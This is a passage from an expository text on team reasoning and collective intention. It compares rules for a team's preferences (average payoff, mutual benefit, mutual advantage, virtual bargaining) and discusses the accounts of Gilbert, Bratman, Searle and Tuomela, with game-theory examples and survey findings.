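Friends compare how much things matter to each of them, so the average may still suit some teams. It is less clear whether sacrifice counts against a theory of teams. Karpus and Radzvilas (2014), in *Team Reasoning and a Rank-Based Function of Team's Interests*, had earlier likened their objection to the complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. They accepted that people make sacrifices for those they love, but thought that each person's own payoffs should already reflect this. They considered such sacrifices unlikely between strangers in a one-off game. Bacharach, however, wanted group identification to explain extreme sacrifices for a cause, which a rule that forbids sacrifice cannot do.

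### Doing better than one could alone

Sugden distinguishes the collective interest of a team, considered as a single entity, from the common interests of its members. His later theory uses common interests. Each player's benchmark is her *maximin payoff*, the highest payoff she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. In a two-player game, a profile is a *mutually beneficial practice* if it gives each player more than this benchmark. Ann and Ben can each guarantee only 0, so the restaurant and the pub are mutually beneficial and the opera is not.

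A trust game shows most clearly how mutual benefit, as Sugden defines it, differs from adding up payoffs. One player can invest a unit of money in a project that the other controls, producing a net surplus of four units. If the second player returns the investment and splits the surplus, both get 2. If she keeps everything, she gets 5 and the investor loses 1. The total is 4 either way, so a team that maximises the total has no reason to prefer the first outcome, but only the first is mutually beneficial by Sugden's definition.

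With three or more players, Sugden requires that everyone beat the benchmark and that every subgroup benefit from the participation of the rest. He illustrates the need for the second condition with three drivers stuck in the same snowdrift. Digging a way out costs 6, shared among those who dig, and is worth 4 to each driver. If all three dig, each gets 2. If only two dig, they get 1 each and the third gets 4. This meets the first condition, because all three do better than the 0 they could guarantee alone, but it fails the second, because the diggers gain nothing from the third driver sitting in the car.

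Sugden could have measured benefits against what self-interested players would achieve, but he thinks this would leave out ordinary trade. If a customer would lose more than she gained by running off with a loaf of bread, self-interest is enough to make her pay the baker, and intending to benefit each other produces no further gain. Both still gain from the sale compared with what each could guarantee without the other, and Sugden wants to allow that both may intend this.

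However, mutual benefit doesn't give Ann a ranking. In Hi-Lo, meeting in the café and meeting on the platform are both mutually beneficial. Under Sugden's schema, she should do her part in a mutually beneficial practice only if she has reason to expect the others to do theirs. If she and Ben usually end up at the pub, she should go there, and likewise for the restaurant. On their first evening out, they have no habit to go by, so she can't work out where to go from the schema alone.

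Sugden accepts this because he is thinking of practices such as the informal rules for giving way on the road. These rules benefit everyone, although they may not be the best possible, and no driver could work them out by asking which traffic system would be best for us. But team reasoning was attractive partly because it gave people a reason to choose High in a Hi-Lo game they had never played. In the later theory, they need some other reason to expect each other to choose High.

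### A measure of mutual advantage

Karpus and Radzvilas keep the idea of mutual benefit but measure how much of it each outcome provides. A player's *individual advantage* is how far an outcome takes her from a reference point towards her favourite outcome. If *u* is her payoff, *r* her reference point and *m* her highest possible payoff, it equals

(*u* − *r*) / (*m* − *r*).

The *mutual advantage* of an outcome is the smallest individual advantage that any player gets from it. The team chooses the outcome with the most mutual advantage, provided that nobody gets less than her maximin payoff.

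The reference point could be the player's worst payoff in the whole game, her worst payoff among the outcomes that best-reply reasoning doesn't rule out, or her maximin payoff. Karpus and Radzvilas use the second in their examples, but all three are 0 for both Ann and Ben. The opera takes Ann all the way to her favourite outcome and Ben nowhere, so its mutual advantage is 0. The restaurant takes each of them halfway, and the pub takes Ben all the way but Ann only a third of the way. The team should therefore go to the restaurant, which has the greatest mutual advantage.

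Multiplying Ben's payoffs by ten does not change this result. The rule still makes a comparison, since it treats half of Ann's possible gain as equal to half of Ben's. Karpus and Radzvilas argue that this compares how far each person's interests advance in the game, not how well off each person is. The distinction is fair, but the rule still gives someone who hardly minds where they go as much influence as someone who cares enormously about the evening.

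The rule can also let an outcome the team would never choose affect its choice. Suppose the opera house is closed. Ann's highest possible payoff is now 6, so the restaurant takes her all the way and Ben halfway, while the pub takes her two thirds of the way and Ben all the way. The pub now has more mutual advantage. So when the opera house is open, the team chooses the restaurant over the pub only because Ann would like the opera much more. Karpus and Radzvilas acknowledge that adding an option can change the team's choice in this way. Their earlier rule used only each player's ranking of the outcomes and counted how many places an outcome moved her up from her maximin level. That rule leaves the restaurant and the pub tied.

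Finding the best outcome may not be enough if the members can't coordinate on it. In another game that Karpus and Radzvilas discuss, two players can meet at either of two indistinguishable options worth 10 to each, or at a third worth 9. If both aim for a ten, they have only an even chance of picking the same one, so each can expect 5, and they do better by choosing the nine. The measure could allow for this if we divided the mutual advantage of each ten by two, but Karpus and Radzvilas generally prefer to treat coordination as a separate question. People also coordinate using clues unrelated to payoffs, such as a star printed beside one option.

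### What we would agree to

Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, propose that people choose what they would agree to do if they could openly bargain. Without actually negotiating with Ben, Ann works out what the two of them would agree to, expects him to do the same, and does her part.

The theory first rules out agreements that either player could exploit, meaning break for their own gain at the other's expense. It then provisionally uses Nash's bargaining theory to choose among the rest. For each agreement, we multiply the players' gains over what they would get without one, and we choose the agreement with the highest product. Ann and Ben get 0 if they miss each other, so the products are 12 × 0 = 0 for the opera, 6 × 3 = 18 for the restaurant and 4 × 6 = 24 for the pub, which means they should go to the pub.

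Under Nash's rule, multiplying Ben's payoffs by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the result stays the same. Sugden writes that any function that assigns a team utility to every profile, across a broad range of games, must compare utilities between people. Nash's rule avoids such comparisons when everyone gains from an agreement, but it cannot rank every profile, because multiplying two losses gives a positive number.

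The rules now give these results for the evening out:

| Rule | Opera | Restaurant | Pub | Where they go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 6 | 4.5 | 5 | Opera |
| Mutual benefit | No | Yes | Yes | Restaurant or pub, if they have reason to expect it |
| Mutual advantage | 0% | 50% | 33% | Restaurant |
| Virtual bargaining | 0 | 18 | 24 | Pub |

Suppose Ann thinks the team should aim for the highest average payoff, while Ben thinks it should do what its members would agree to in a bargain. She goes to the opera and he goes to the pub, even though both have asked "what should we do?" and each may know the other's payoffs exactly. The premise that everyone knows what the team wants therefore requires much more than group identification.

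Chater (2014) describes virtual bargaining as a type of team reasoning in which the team does what its members would agree to if they bargained. Other forms of team reasoning can recommend cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but virtual bargainers do not agree to cooperate because each player could exploit the agreement by defecting. Misyak and Chater acknowledge that their theory doesn't directly explain why people often cooperate in this game.

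To show what the theory can explain, they use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 30, mutual defection pays each 20, and defecting against a cooperator pays 40. They add a third option, which is to cooperate and set a booby trap that costs 1 and leaves a defector with −100. In standard game theory, neither player would set a trap, because cooperating without one always pays slightly more, so both would defect and get 20. But if both set traps, they get 29 each and neither can exploit the other. The players could do even better by each setting a trap slightly more than one time in fourteen, which is just enough to make defection unprofitable.

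In an experiment, 18 students defected in 92.5 per cent of their choices in the ordinary game but in only 8.9 per cent when both players could set traps. They set traps in 21.7 per cent of their choices. These results agree with virtual bargaining, but people who choose somewhat at random might also set enough traps to deter defection. Misyak and Chater propose testing a weaker trap, which would deter defection only if people set it nearly every time. People choosing somewhat at random could not set it that often, because they still choose the better-paying option more often, and cooperating without a trap always pays more than setting one.

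In virtual bargaining, what the team wants follows entirely from what its members want. Sugden's friends would all rather be in a wine bar, so they would immediately agree to go to one.

### Choosing a function to fit the outcome

There are so many possible team payoff functions that a theorist may be able to justify any Pareto-optimal outcome by choosing a suitable one. In *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, Istrate (2020) considers a couple who can go together to either of two concerts. The first gives them payoffs of 6 and 1, and the second gives them 3 and 2. A team that cares most about its worst-off member chooses the second concert, while a team that maximises the total, or the payoff of its best-off member, chooses the first. Istrate compares the rule that favours the best-off member to parents making sacrifices for a child. Under that rule, even a lone cooperator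 in a Prisoner's Dilemma could be a team reasoner, sacrificing herself so that the other player does well.

The problem is general, because we can construct a team payoff function that favours any Pareto-optimal outcome. We subtract each member's payoff in that outcome from her payoff in every outcome, and let the team's payoff for each outcome be the smallest difference. To send Ann and Ben to the restaurant, we subtract 6 from Ann's payoffs and 3 from Ben's. The restaurant then scores 0, the pub −2, the opera −3 and missing each other −6. The favoured outcome always scores highest, because any outcome with different payoffs leaves someone with less. If we add a tiny fraction of the total payoff, the function also meets Bacharach's Pareto condition. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, every outcome except mutual defection is Pareto-optimal, and we can explain mutual defection by saying that the players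 reasoned as individuals, so without further limits the theory can explain anything the two players do.

The objection does not affect Hi-Lo, which has only one Pareto-optimal outcome. For other games, the best reply is that economists accept the same freedom in individual utility functions, as long as the function stays fixed when they predict the next choice. A theory of team reasoning can meet this standard by using one rule for many games. The measure of mutual advantage is such a rule once we fix the reference point, and the example of the evening out shows that its prediction can differ from those of rival rules. But someone who says only that the team's payoff rises with its members' payoffs can't give this reply.

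Sugden has a harder time using the reply if groups can rank pubs above wine bars when no member does. No formula based on individual payoffs would then work for all groups, so he would have to learn each group's ranking from some of its choices and test it on others. Karpus and Radzvilas doubt that observing choices will be enough even for their own approach, and suggest also looking at what people say about their reasons.

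### Whether there is an agent at all

The philosopher Stephen Butterfill questions whether a team can have preferences. In *Three strategies for shared intention* (2025), he asks whether there are *aggregate subjects*, agents made up of other agents, and whether they can have intentions. Team reasoning seems to offer a simple answer. If having a ranking that meets the axioms is enough to make Ann an agent with preferences, it should be enough to make Ann and Ben together one too.

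Butterfill's lecture notes on *The Autonomy Dilemma (Objection to Pacherie)* challenge this answer in response to the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, who uses team reasoning to explain what it is for people to share an intention. If a pair's preferences are autonomous, as in Sugden's pub example, they need not follow from the members' own. The pair will then meet the axioms only by accident unless both people agree on what its preferences are, when each is acting for the pair, and which part each has. If one of them tries to change what the pair wants by acting differently and fails, the pair's choices will no longer fit together. A department might manage this if its head announces what the department wants, but near strangers also do things together on the spur of the moment, without any such arrangement. If the pair's preferences are not autonomous, Butterfill sees no need for an aggregate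 subject, because there are just two people pursuing their own interests and hoping it turns out well.

The second half of the dilemma is easier to answer. A team's ranking can depend entirely on its members' rankings and still differ from each of them. Ranked by mutual advantage, the restaurant comes first for Ann and Ben as a pair, the pub second and the opera last, but Ann puts the opera first and Ben puts the pub first. Butterfill has since conceded that this half of the dilemma was too hasty as an objection to Bacharach, whose Pareto condition links the team's preferences to its members' without making them the same. He still thinks the larger argument succeeds.

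The first half requires more agreement than a brief encounter needs. Two strangers pushing a car out of the snow have to agree that they want it out and that both should push. They don't have to agree about anything else, including what they will want tomorrow. This reply is weaker when outcomes are uncertain. Bacharach used expected team payoffs to calculate when to cooperate with someone who may not see the problem as "ours", and these payoffs represent what the team wants only if its ranking of lotteries meets the continuity and independence axioms. Two strangers are unlikely to share a view of how much risk to take for the sake of the pair. Sugden's later theory avoids this difficulty because it has no team utility function, so the group doesn't have to meet any axioms.

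## How does joint commitment create a collective preference?

Butterfill doubts that a pair can have preferences of its own unless both people agree on what those preferences are and who will do what. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert (2009) describes how people settle such things together by making a joint commitment, which none of them can cancel alone.

### Making a joint commitment

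If Ann asks "Would you like to dance?" and Ben says yes, each has openly expressed readiness for a commitment that binds them both. The joint commitment exists once this is common knowledge between them. It differs from a pair of personal promises, and from each saying "I will if you will", which could leave both waiting for the other to go first. Gilbert explains in *Life in Groups* that each person's readiness is unconditional, but the commitment takes effect only when everyone has expressed it. The treaty that Gold and Sugden use to explain endorsement takes effect in much the same way.

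People can make a joint commitment without speaking. If Isaac sees Maria struggling to lift a suitcase into her car and rushes over to help, that may be enough to create one. People can also make a joint commitment under threat, or without knowing each other, as the inhabitants of an island might. They can authorise someone to make further commitments for them. A man who asks his wife "Whose parents are we visiting this Christmas?" may assume that she has already decided for both of them, in which case he has a commitment without yet knowing what it is.

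Every joint commitment is a commitment to do something "as a body", such as intend, believe or prefer. The people involved must act, as far as they can, like a single person with that intention, belief or preference. Suppose Jack and Jill are jointly committed to intending as a body to paint the spare room this weekend. When they discuss the weekend with each other, or speak for the two of them, they should talk like representatives of one person who intends to paint the room. If a friend asks Jill about her own plans, she can still speak for herself and say that she is helping Jack.

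Gilbert calls a set of people with a joint commitment a plural subject. She now tends to avoid the phrase because readers took it to imply a group mind, which she doesn't believe in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, her talk of plural subjects is arguably best read as a claim about the special rights and obligations between people who act together.

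### Three tests for a shared intention

Someone who says "We're going shopping" usually means more than that each person intends to go shopping. Gilbert proposes three tests for any account of what else they mean.

Gilbert's *disjunction criterion* is that people can share an intention without having matching personal intentions. Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, Ned privately decides to go only halfway, but he puts off telling Olive. They meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go, and Olive says to the top. Gilbert thinks Olive's answer is true, and that it would still be true if Olive had secretly given up too. She also argues that two people who agree to go to the library immediately share an intention to go, although their agreement doesn't guarantee that either of them personally intends to.

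The version in which both have given up is harder to accept. We could equally say that they no longer intend to reach the top, and that each is pretending to the other that they do. The answer depends on whether "our intention" means the state of mind that guides what they do or the plan they made and haven't called off. Ordinary speech seems to allow both meanings.

The *concurrence criterion* is that nobody can change or cancel a shared intention, or withdraw from it, without the others' agreement. For example, Queenie and Rom are walking to town to do some shopping. Halfway there, Queenie stops and announces that she isn't going any further. Rom is likely to think that she can't decide that on her own, because they are on their way to the shops. He would have reacted differently if she had asked whether he minded. People can waive this requirement in advance, as when Rom has already agreed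 that Queenie may stop whenever she likes.

This test is a problem for any account that builds shared intentions out of personal ones. Queenie can drop a personal intention whenever she changes her mind, so if their shared intention consisted of her intention and Rom's, she could end it alone.

The *obligation criterion* is that each person owes it to the others to act as the shared intention requires. Earlier on the same walk, Queenie slows down, Rom tells her to hurry up, and she says sorry. Her apology assumes that Rom has the standing to complain, which a passer-by would not have. Someone can have this standing even when they should not use it. If a rebuke would make Queenie seriously ill, for example, Rom should probably keep quiet.

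Joint commitment passes the first test because it doesn't consist of personal intentions, and the second because only the people who made it, acting together, can undo it. To explain the obligations, Gilbert borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that to demand something one has a right to is to demand it as one's own. Rom and Queenie together determined what each of them should do, so in a sense Queenie's walking on already belongs to both of them. The word "belongs" may not explain much by itself, but the idea behind it is that Rom, unlike the passer-by, helped to make the commitment that Queenie is breaking.

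These obligations are not moral. On this account, two people who plan a robbery together are obligated to each other to do their parts, even though neither should.

### What it is for us to prefer something

Gilbert (2001), in *Collective preferences, obligations, and rational choice*, asks whether a group can have preferences that do not reduce to its members' personal preferences. In one of her examples, someone says that their ideal walk would follow rougher paths "than we prefer as a family". The remark makes sense, and Gilbert thinks every member of a family could prefer something other than what the family prefers.

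On the account in *Life in Groups*, the family prefers well-marked paths if its members are jointly committed to prefer them as a body. A father who loves scrambling over rocks should then suggest a well-marked path when he plans a family walk. If his children ask why, he can answer "we like the easy paths" without misreporting his own taste. He can still tell a friend that he prefers the rocks, and go there alone.

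The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* uses an example to illustrate how, on Gilbert's view, a group's belief is independent of its members' attitudes. A company has a committee on its dress code and another on its phone system, and by coincidence the same people sit on both. They all think that spandex is unsuitable for the office, and they all know that the others think so. The dress code committee may hold this view while the phone committee has no view. Preferences could work the same way, with one committee preferring a strict dress code and the other having no preference. Sugden's pub example used two groups of friends with the same tastes, but these committees have the same members, so no formula that takes only the members' personal utilities as input can correctly represent both committees' preferences.

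If the friends have a joint commitment to prefer pubs, Gilbert's theory also implies that one who books a wine bar without asking has let the others down, and that they may complain, "We go to pubs." Sugden's definition of a team preference doesn't imply this. In Gilbert's theory, a group can also keep a preference it has recently failed to act on, as long as its members haven't given it up.

These collective preferences may not amount to a full utility function. Gilbert thinks that norms of consistency apply to shared intentions much as they do to personal ones. If the same holds for preferences, friends who have committed themselves to preferring pubs to wine bars, and wine bars to nightclubs, would be at fault if they then insisted on a nightclub over a pub. But they may never have settled how cinemas compare with the other options. Their collective ranking would then be incomplete, and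 a utility function that gave cinemas a number would add a preference they don't have.

### Why the reason is not one more desire

According to Gilbert, people who have a joint commitment ought to conform to it, other things being equal. Their contrary inclinations and desires "do not count against" conforming, though moral considerations can. For example, Queenie should stop walking if she finds an injured stranger by the road, but a sudden longing to go home, however strong, does not release her from the commitment.

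An economist might reply that Ann simply values keeping her commitments, and might add that value to her utility. Suppose she and Ben have made a joint commitment to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. If keeping it is worth 2 to her, cooperating gives her 5 instead of 4 when Ben cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 when he defects, so she cooperates.

If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 4 to 10 and Ann expects Ben to cooperate, the same utility function implies that she should defect, because 10 is more than 5. On Gilbert's account, the higher payoff doesn't change what she ought to do. We could raise the value of keeping the commitment to 8, but then a payoff of 12 for defecting would outweigh it.

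Suppose that Ann would not accept even a small extra risk of breaking her commitment for any prize. She prefers keeping it and winning £10 to keeping it and winning nothing, and she prefers both to breaking it and winning £1 million. The continuity axiom requires some lottery between the best and worst of these options to be exactly as good as the middle one. But any lottery that includes a chance of breaking the commitment is worse for her than the middle option, and a lottery without that chance gives her the best option for certain, which is better than the middle one. Her preferences therefore violate continuity, and no expected utility function represents them.

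Few people are so strict, and Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, doesn't claim that they are. She notes that people may do their part to avoid a rebuke or to avoid letting their fellows down, which are personal desires that a utility function can include. But she claims that a collective goal can explain what someone does even without such desires. "We are storming the Bastille" is enough to explain why I am rushing forward. A modeller who only wants to predict whether Ann will cooperate may therefore do well with a number for the value she places on commitments, at least while the temptations stay within a familiar range. But the number misrepresents her reason if she thinks her temptations are irrelevant, not merely outweighed.

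Some philosophers doubt that willing something can create an "ought". If Ann decides to go running and can release herself from the decision whenever she likes, it is unclear how the decision binds her. Gilbert replies that this objection does not apply to joint commitments, because several people make a joint commitment and none of them can undo it alone. That removes one source of doubt, but it doesn't explain why two people's wills should create a reason if one person's cannot.

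The theory also resolves the Prisoner's Dilemma differently from team reasoning. In *Rationality in collective action*, Gilbert (2006) treats the payoffs as measures of the players' inclinations, and argues that a suitable collective intention resolves the problem for people who are rational in a broader sense than game theory's. On this interpretation, a promise to cooperate can help even though each player would still like to break it. But if the payoffs already include everything that motivates Ann, they should reflect her commitment, and Binmore could say that she and Ben are no longer playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

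In Hi-Lo, a joint commitment helps if Ann and Ben agreed in advance to meet in the café. It does not help if they lose each other before agreeing on a place and have no way to express their readiness to commit. Team reasoners could still both work out that they should go to the café. If Ann and Ben had instead agreed to meet on the cold platform, they would have a reason to go there until they agreed to change the plan, even though the café is better for both. Joint commitment can thus give people a different collective preference from the one they would have reached by asking what was best for them.

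### Bratman's alternative

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that personal intentions are enough for a shared intention if they fit together in the right way. On his account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, you and I intend to wash the dishes together if:

1. I intend that we wash the dishes, and so do you.
2. Each of us intends that we do so because of both these intentions, and by way of plans that mesh.
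3. All this is common knowledge between us.

Plans can mesh without being the same. If I want to use a particular brand of washing-up liquid and you want hot water, we can do both. But if you insist on a different brand and neither of us will give way, our plans don't mesh and we don't share an intention. Bratman arrives at these conditions by asking what shared intentions do for us. They coordinate our actions and plans and give us a framework for bargaining over who washes and who dries. Interlocking personal intentions can do all this, so he sees no need for a further kind of commitment.

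Gilbert replies that a joint commitment would serve these purposes better, because nobody can get out of it just by changing their mind. Even if she is right, this does not show that people who share an intention have made a joint commitment. People often do the washing-up together, for example, on a looser understanding.

Bratman accepts that people who act together often have obligations to each other, but he thinks these are usually familiar moral obligations, and that sometimes there are none. He imagines two people who meet by chance on Fifth Avenue and walk together from 65th Street, chatting, until one of them turns off at 59th. He finds it "strained to insist" that either needed the other's permission to leave. He also imagines two singers who enjoy their duets but have each publicly reserved the right to stop.

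Gilbert appeals to a background understanding in both cases. The singers have in effect agreed that each may proceed as if there were no obligations. The walkers, in Gilbert's version, are walking together only for as long as it suits them both, so the one who leaves breaks no commitment. These descriptions are natural, but similar appeals could explain away almost any case in which people act together and seem to owe each other nothing. The appeal is more convincing for the singers, who have said what they want, than for the walkers, who may not have thought about it.

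In Bratman's coercion example, I threaten to blow up your house unless you agree to play tennis with me tomorrow, and you agree. Bratman thinks that I am not entitled to your turning up. Gilbert thinks that you do owe it to me, but that you may be fully justified in staying at home, and that I may be wrong to complain. If Bratman uses "entitled" in a moral sense and Gilbert uses it in another, both could be right, and his example doesn't show that her kind of obligation is missing.

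Bratman also suggests that the obligations may come from moral principles about the expectations that people create in others. If Rom has relied on Queenie's company, it would be wrong of her to abandon him without good reason. Gilbert objects that such a principle might show that Queenie should keep walking, but not that she owes it to Rom in particular or that he may demand it as his. How strong this objection is depends on how sharply we distinguish wronging someone from owing him something. Many people would say that if Queenie wrongs Rom by leaving, that is enough to give him standing to demand that she stay.

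If Bratman is right, what a group intends depends entirely on its members' attitudes and how they are related. We still could not work out the group's intention from its members' tastes. Each of Sugden's friends could prefer wine bars but personally intend that they go to the pub, because the others intend it too.

### Do people recognise these obligations?

Gilbert and Bratman both rely on what seems natural to say about everyday examples, but they disagree about what that is. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar therefore surveyed 898 American adults in six online studies, reported in *Normativity in joint action* (2019). Each participant read one version of a short story and answered questions on scales from 0 to 6.

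The first study, with 153 participants, used three versions of a story in which Will's car has broken down. Alexander either walks past, pushes the car for a few seconds and leaves without a word, or offers to help, pushes for many minutes and leaves without a word. When asked whether Alexander should tell Will that he is leaving, participants gave median answers of 0, 4 and 3.5, respectively. They did not think Alexander had more of an obligation to help in one version than in another, so a general duty to help strangers does not explain the difference.

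The evidence about rebukes is weaker. A second group of 152 people rated how acceptable it would be for Will to call out "Hey, where are you going?" The median rating was 1 when Alexander had walked past and 3 when he had pushed briefly, but the difference across all three versions narrowly missed statistical significance. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar suggest that it seems ungrateful to rebuke someone who has just helped you, even if you have the standing to.

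They then turned to Bratman's example of a walk down Fifth Avenue, in which neither person is doing the other a favour. Participants saw a much stronger obligation to give notice when the two people had been chatting than when they had only walked side by side. They also saw more of a right to call out the person who left, but the median rose only from 0 to 1. Most people still thought that the person left behind had little or no right to complain, which is close to Bratman's view. He also claimed that neither walker needs permission to leave, and the studies asked only about giving notice. Someone who says "I'm off now, bye" has given notice without asking permission, and ordinary politeness might require giving notice.

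Another study tested the reverse, whether a rebuke leads people to infer joint action. Participants read about a tall man following a shorter one out of a lift. In some versions, the shorter man glances back to hurry him along or says "Come on, hurry up!" Participants were more likely to think the two were acting together in these versions. This fits the idea that people associate rebukes with joint action, though we might also infer that the men know each other simply because strangers rarely talk to each other that way.

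The last study bears on whether the obligations are moral. In one version, a cash machine malfunctions and two people in the booth grab the notes that fly out. In the other, two men are breaking into the machine, one with a crowbar and the other with a bag for the money. In both versions, one person suddenly leaves. Participants' median rating of his obligation to tell the other was 0 in the first version and 5 in the second, although they thought the break-in very wrong. This is hard to explain if the only obligations are moral ones that favour the joint action, because a would-be robber's moral duty is to stop. But participants also judged the burglary worse than grabbing the loose notes, and Gomez-Lavin and Rachar acknowledge that they did not vary wrongness separately from acting together. Participants may also have thought that the man with the crowbar deserved a warning because his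 partner's departure could put him in more danger.

The studies suggest that people recognise some obligation between those who act together, but not that they recognise everything Gilbert describes. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar point out that she thinks each person must do his or her part and needs the others' agreement to leave, rather than just announcing a departure. After further surveys, they concluded that people's intuitions support neither her side of the debate nor Bratman's as it stands. When the philosopher Guido Löhr criticised their conclusions, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023) replied with new experiments.

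Gilbert cites work in developmental psychology as evidence that children grasp joint commitment from an early age, and notes that some primatologists attribute it to other primates too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents joint commitment as a remedy for the temptation to drop out of a shared task, since it entitles each partner to rebuke the other for doing so. A child who protests when her playmate leaves may just be disappointed that the game is over. Her protest is better evidence that she thinks he owes her something if she protests when they had agreed to play together but not when they had merely been playing side by side.

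## What does Tuomela's we-mode add?

Gilbert explains shared intentions by a commitment that people make together. Raimo Tuomela, a Finnish philosopher, at first explained them as combinations of the participants' personal intentions and beliefs. He later came to think that acting as a group member involves a distinct way of thinking, the we-mode, which cannot be reduced to private attitudes. If he is right, a we-preference is more than a personal preference about how the group fares.

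### Intending to do one's part

Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller published their analysis of "we-intentions" in 1988. Suppose Ann and Ben are going to carry a table into the garden. As Gold and Sugden present the analysis, Ann has a we-intention to carry it with Ben if:

1. She intends to lift her end.
2. She believes that Ben will lift his.
3. She believes that Ben believes she will lift hers, and so on.

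Gold and Sugden object that these conditions are too easy to meet. In any Nash equilibrium, each player intends her own action and correctly expects the other's. They illustrate the problem with the Hawk–Dove game, in which two people come into conflict over something valuable. Each can play dove, which means offering to share it but backing down if the other tries to take everything, or hawk, which means demanding all of it and being ready to fight.

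| | Ben: dove | Ben: hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: dove** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann: hawk** | 3, 0 | −5, −5 |

Suppose Ann and Ben both know that people in Ann's position nearly always play hawk and people in Ben's nearly always play dove. Ann demands everything because she expects Ben to back down, and he backs down because he expects her to fight. Each intends an action, expects the other's, and knows what the other expects. By the three conditions, they have a we-intention that Ann take everything, though Ben would surely not describe it that way.

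The same goes for mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If two people overfish a lake because each gains by doing so whatever the other does, they meet the conditions, but they haven't planned to empty the lake together.

Tuomela and Miller do limit their analysis to joint social actions, and they require each person to act in order that the participants succeed in the whole action. Gold and Sugden accept that this may exclude the overfishing, because neither person is aiming for both to overfish. It is less clear that it excludes Hawk–Dove. Ann wants the profile in which she plays hawk and Ben plays dove, since it gives her 3, and she plays hawk to bring it about. Ben would rather share, but once he expects Ann to play hawk, he prefers this profile to a fight and plays dove to secure it. Ann and Ben can therefore each aim at this profile without aiming at it together.

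The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on shared agency give a better reply. Tuomela and Miller require people to intend to do their *parts*, and the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma don't see themselves as doing that. The reply extends to Hawk–Dove, since Ben backs down to avoid getting hurt and doesn't think of it as his part in anything.

But this analysis relies heavily on the word "part". One driver at a narrow bridge might wait because the oncoming lorry is bigger than his. Another might wait because he regards giving way as his part in how drivers get across safely. Both expect the same things and do the same thing, but only the second is doing his part in something joint. If doing one's part means contributing to what we intend to do together, the analysis presupposes the idea it was meant to explain. The encyclopedia's notes suggest that this circularity may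 not matter to someone who only wants to know what shared intentions consist of. It matters more to someone who wants to explain the idea to a person who doesn't already have it.

### Searle's primitive "we"

The philosopher John Searle also thought that Tuomela and Miller's conditions let in too much. In his 1990 example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people sitting on the grass all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Each intends only to get out of the rain. Actors who make the same movements as part of a play intend something together, although an onlooker might see no difference.

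Searle concluded that no set of intentions of the form "I intend", even combined with beliefs about other people's intentions, amounts to "we intend". He thought the capacity for we-intentions was biologically primitive and shared by many other species. However, he did not believe in group minds. He thought a we-intention exists in one person's head, and that even a brain in a vat that wrongly believed it had companions could have one. So an attitude can be irreducibly about "us" and still belong to an individual.

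Searle still had to explain how "we intend" leads each person to do something different. In his example, Jones stirs a hollandaise sauce while Smith pours. Jones cannot intend to do Smith's pouring. According to Searle, Jones intends that *we* make the sauce by means of *me* stirring. Gold and Sugden ask what stops Ann from intending, in the same way, that we play hawk and dove by means of her playing hawk. Searle could answer that she and Ben are not cooperating towards a collective goal, but he doesn't analyse cooperation or collective goals. His account therefore depends on much the same unexplained idea as Tuomela and Miller's.

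Letting a we-intention exist in only one person's mind also creates a problem. If none of the actors knew that the others had the same we-intention, it would be an accident that they performed the scene together. As Chant, Hindriks and Preyer point out in *Beyond the Big Four and the Big Five*, Searle later required each participant to have beliefs about what the others intend to do. Tuomela and Miller's account included such a requirement from the start.

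Searle may be right that intending something together feels different from intending it alone. But if we can say only that we-intentions are primitive, we can't explain much about how having one affects what a person does next. Tuomela's later theory explains more. Like Searle, he gave up reducing we-intentions to individual ones, but he described the we-mode by its function in people's thinking and acting.

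### One decision in three modes

Tuomela's later theory, set out most fully in his 2013 book *Social Ontology*, distinguishes acting as a private person (the I-mode) from acting as a group member (the we-mode). The I-mode has two forms. In the private I-mode, a person pursues her own ends. In the pro-group I-mode, she pursues the group's goal, but still as a private person who has decided to help.

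Suppose Ann belongs to a sailing club that has decided to paint its clubhouse on Saturday, and she turns up with a brush.

In the private I-mode, she has her own reasons for painting the clubhouse. She has booked it for her birthday party and wants it to look nice. If a friend offers her a day at the beach, she compares that with painting and does whichever she prefers.

In the pro-group I-mode, Ann wants the club to get its clubhouse painted, and she has privately committed herself to helping. She asks what she can do. If she hears on Friday that twenty people are coming, she may decide that she can help the club more by staying at home and applying for a grant. She doesn't need anyone's permission to change her mind.

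In the we-mode, Ann comes because the club has accepted painting the clubhouse as its goal and the window frames are her part. Tuomela, in *Response to Kirk Ludwig’s paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning*, defends three marks of this way of acting:

- *Group reason.* Ann acts because of a fact about the group, here that the club has adopted this plan. She need not have any private reason to paint.
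- *Collectivity.* The goal is satisfied for one member only if it is satisfied for all of them, so they stand or fall together. When Ann has finished the windows but the walls are still bare, she hasn't yet achieved what she was there to do.
- *Collective commitment.* The members have bound themselves together to the goal, and they are committed to one another as well. If Ann wants to drop out, she would normally need the club's permission.

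Collective commitment resembles Gilbert's joint commitment, but Tuomela doesn't think it always creates obligations between members. Sometimes it involves only a technical "ought". For example, if a club has decided to paint a building, the windows ought to be painted because they are part of the building.

Tuomela also holds that a single action cannot be in both modes at once, because what counts as success differs between them. This makes it hard to classify Ann's action if she paints partly because it is the club's plan and partly because of her party, as a real person might.

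The we-mode is easy enough to distinguish from the private I-mode. The pro-group I-mode is much closer to it, and the philosopher Seumas Miller argues in *Joint Actions: We-Mode and I-Mode* that Tuomela cannot satisfactorily tell the two apart. Kirk Ludwig, who thinks we can understand group action with the concepts we use for individual action, argues that an individualist can satisfy all three of Tuomela's marks of the we-mode.

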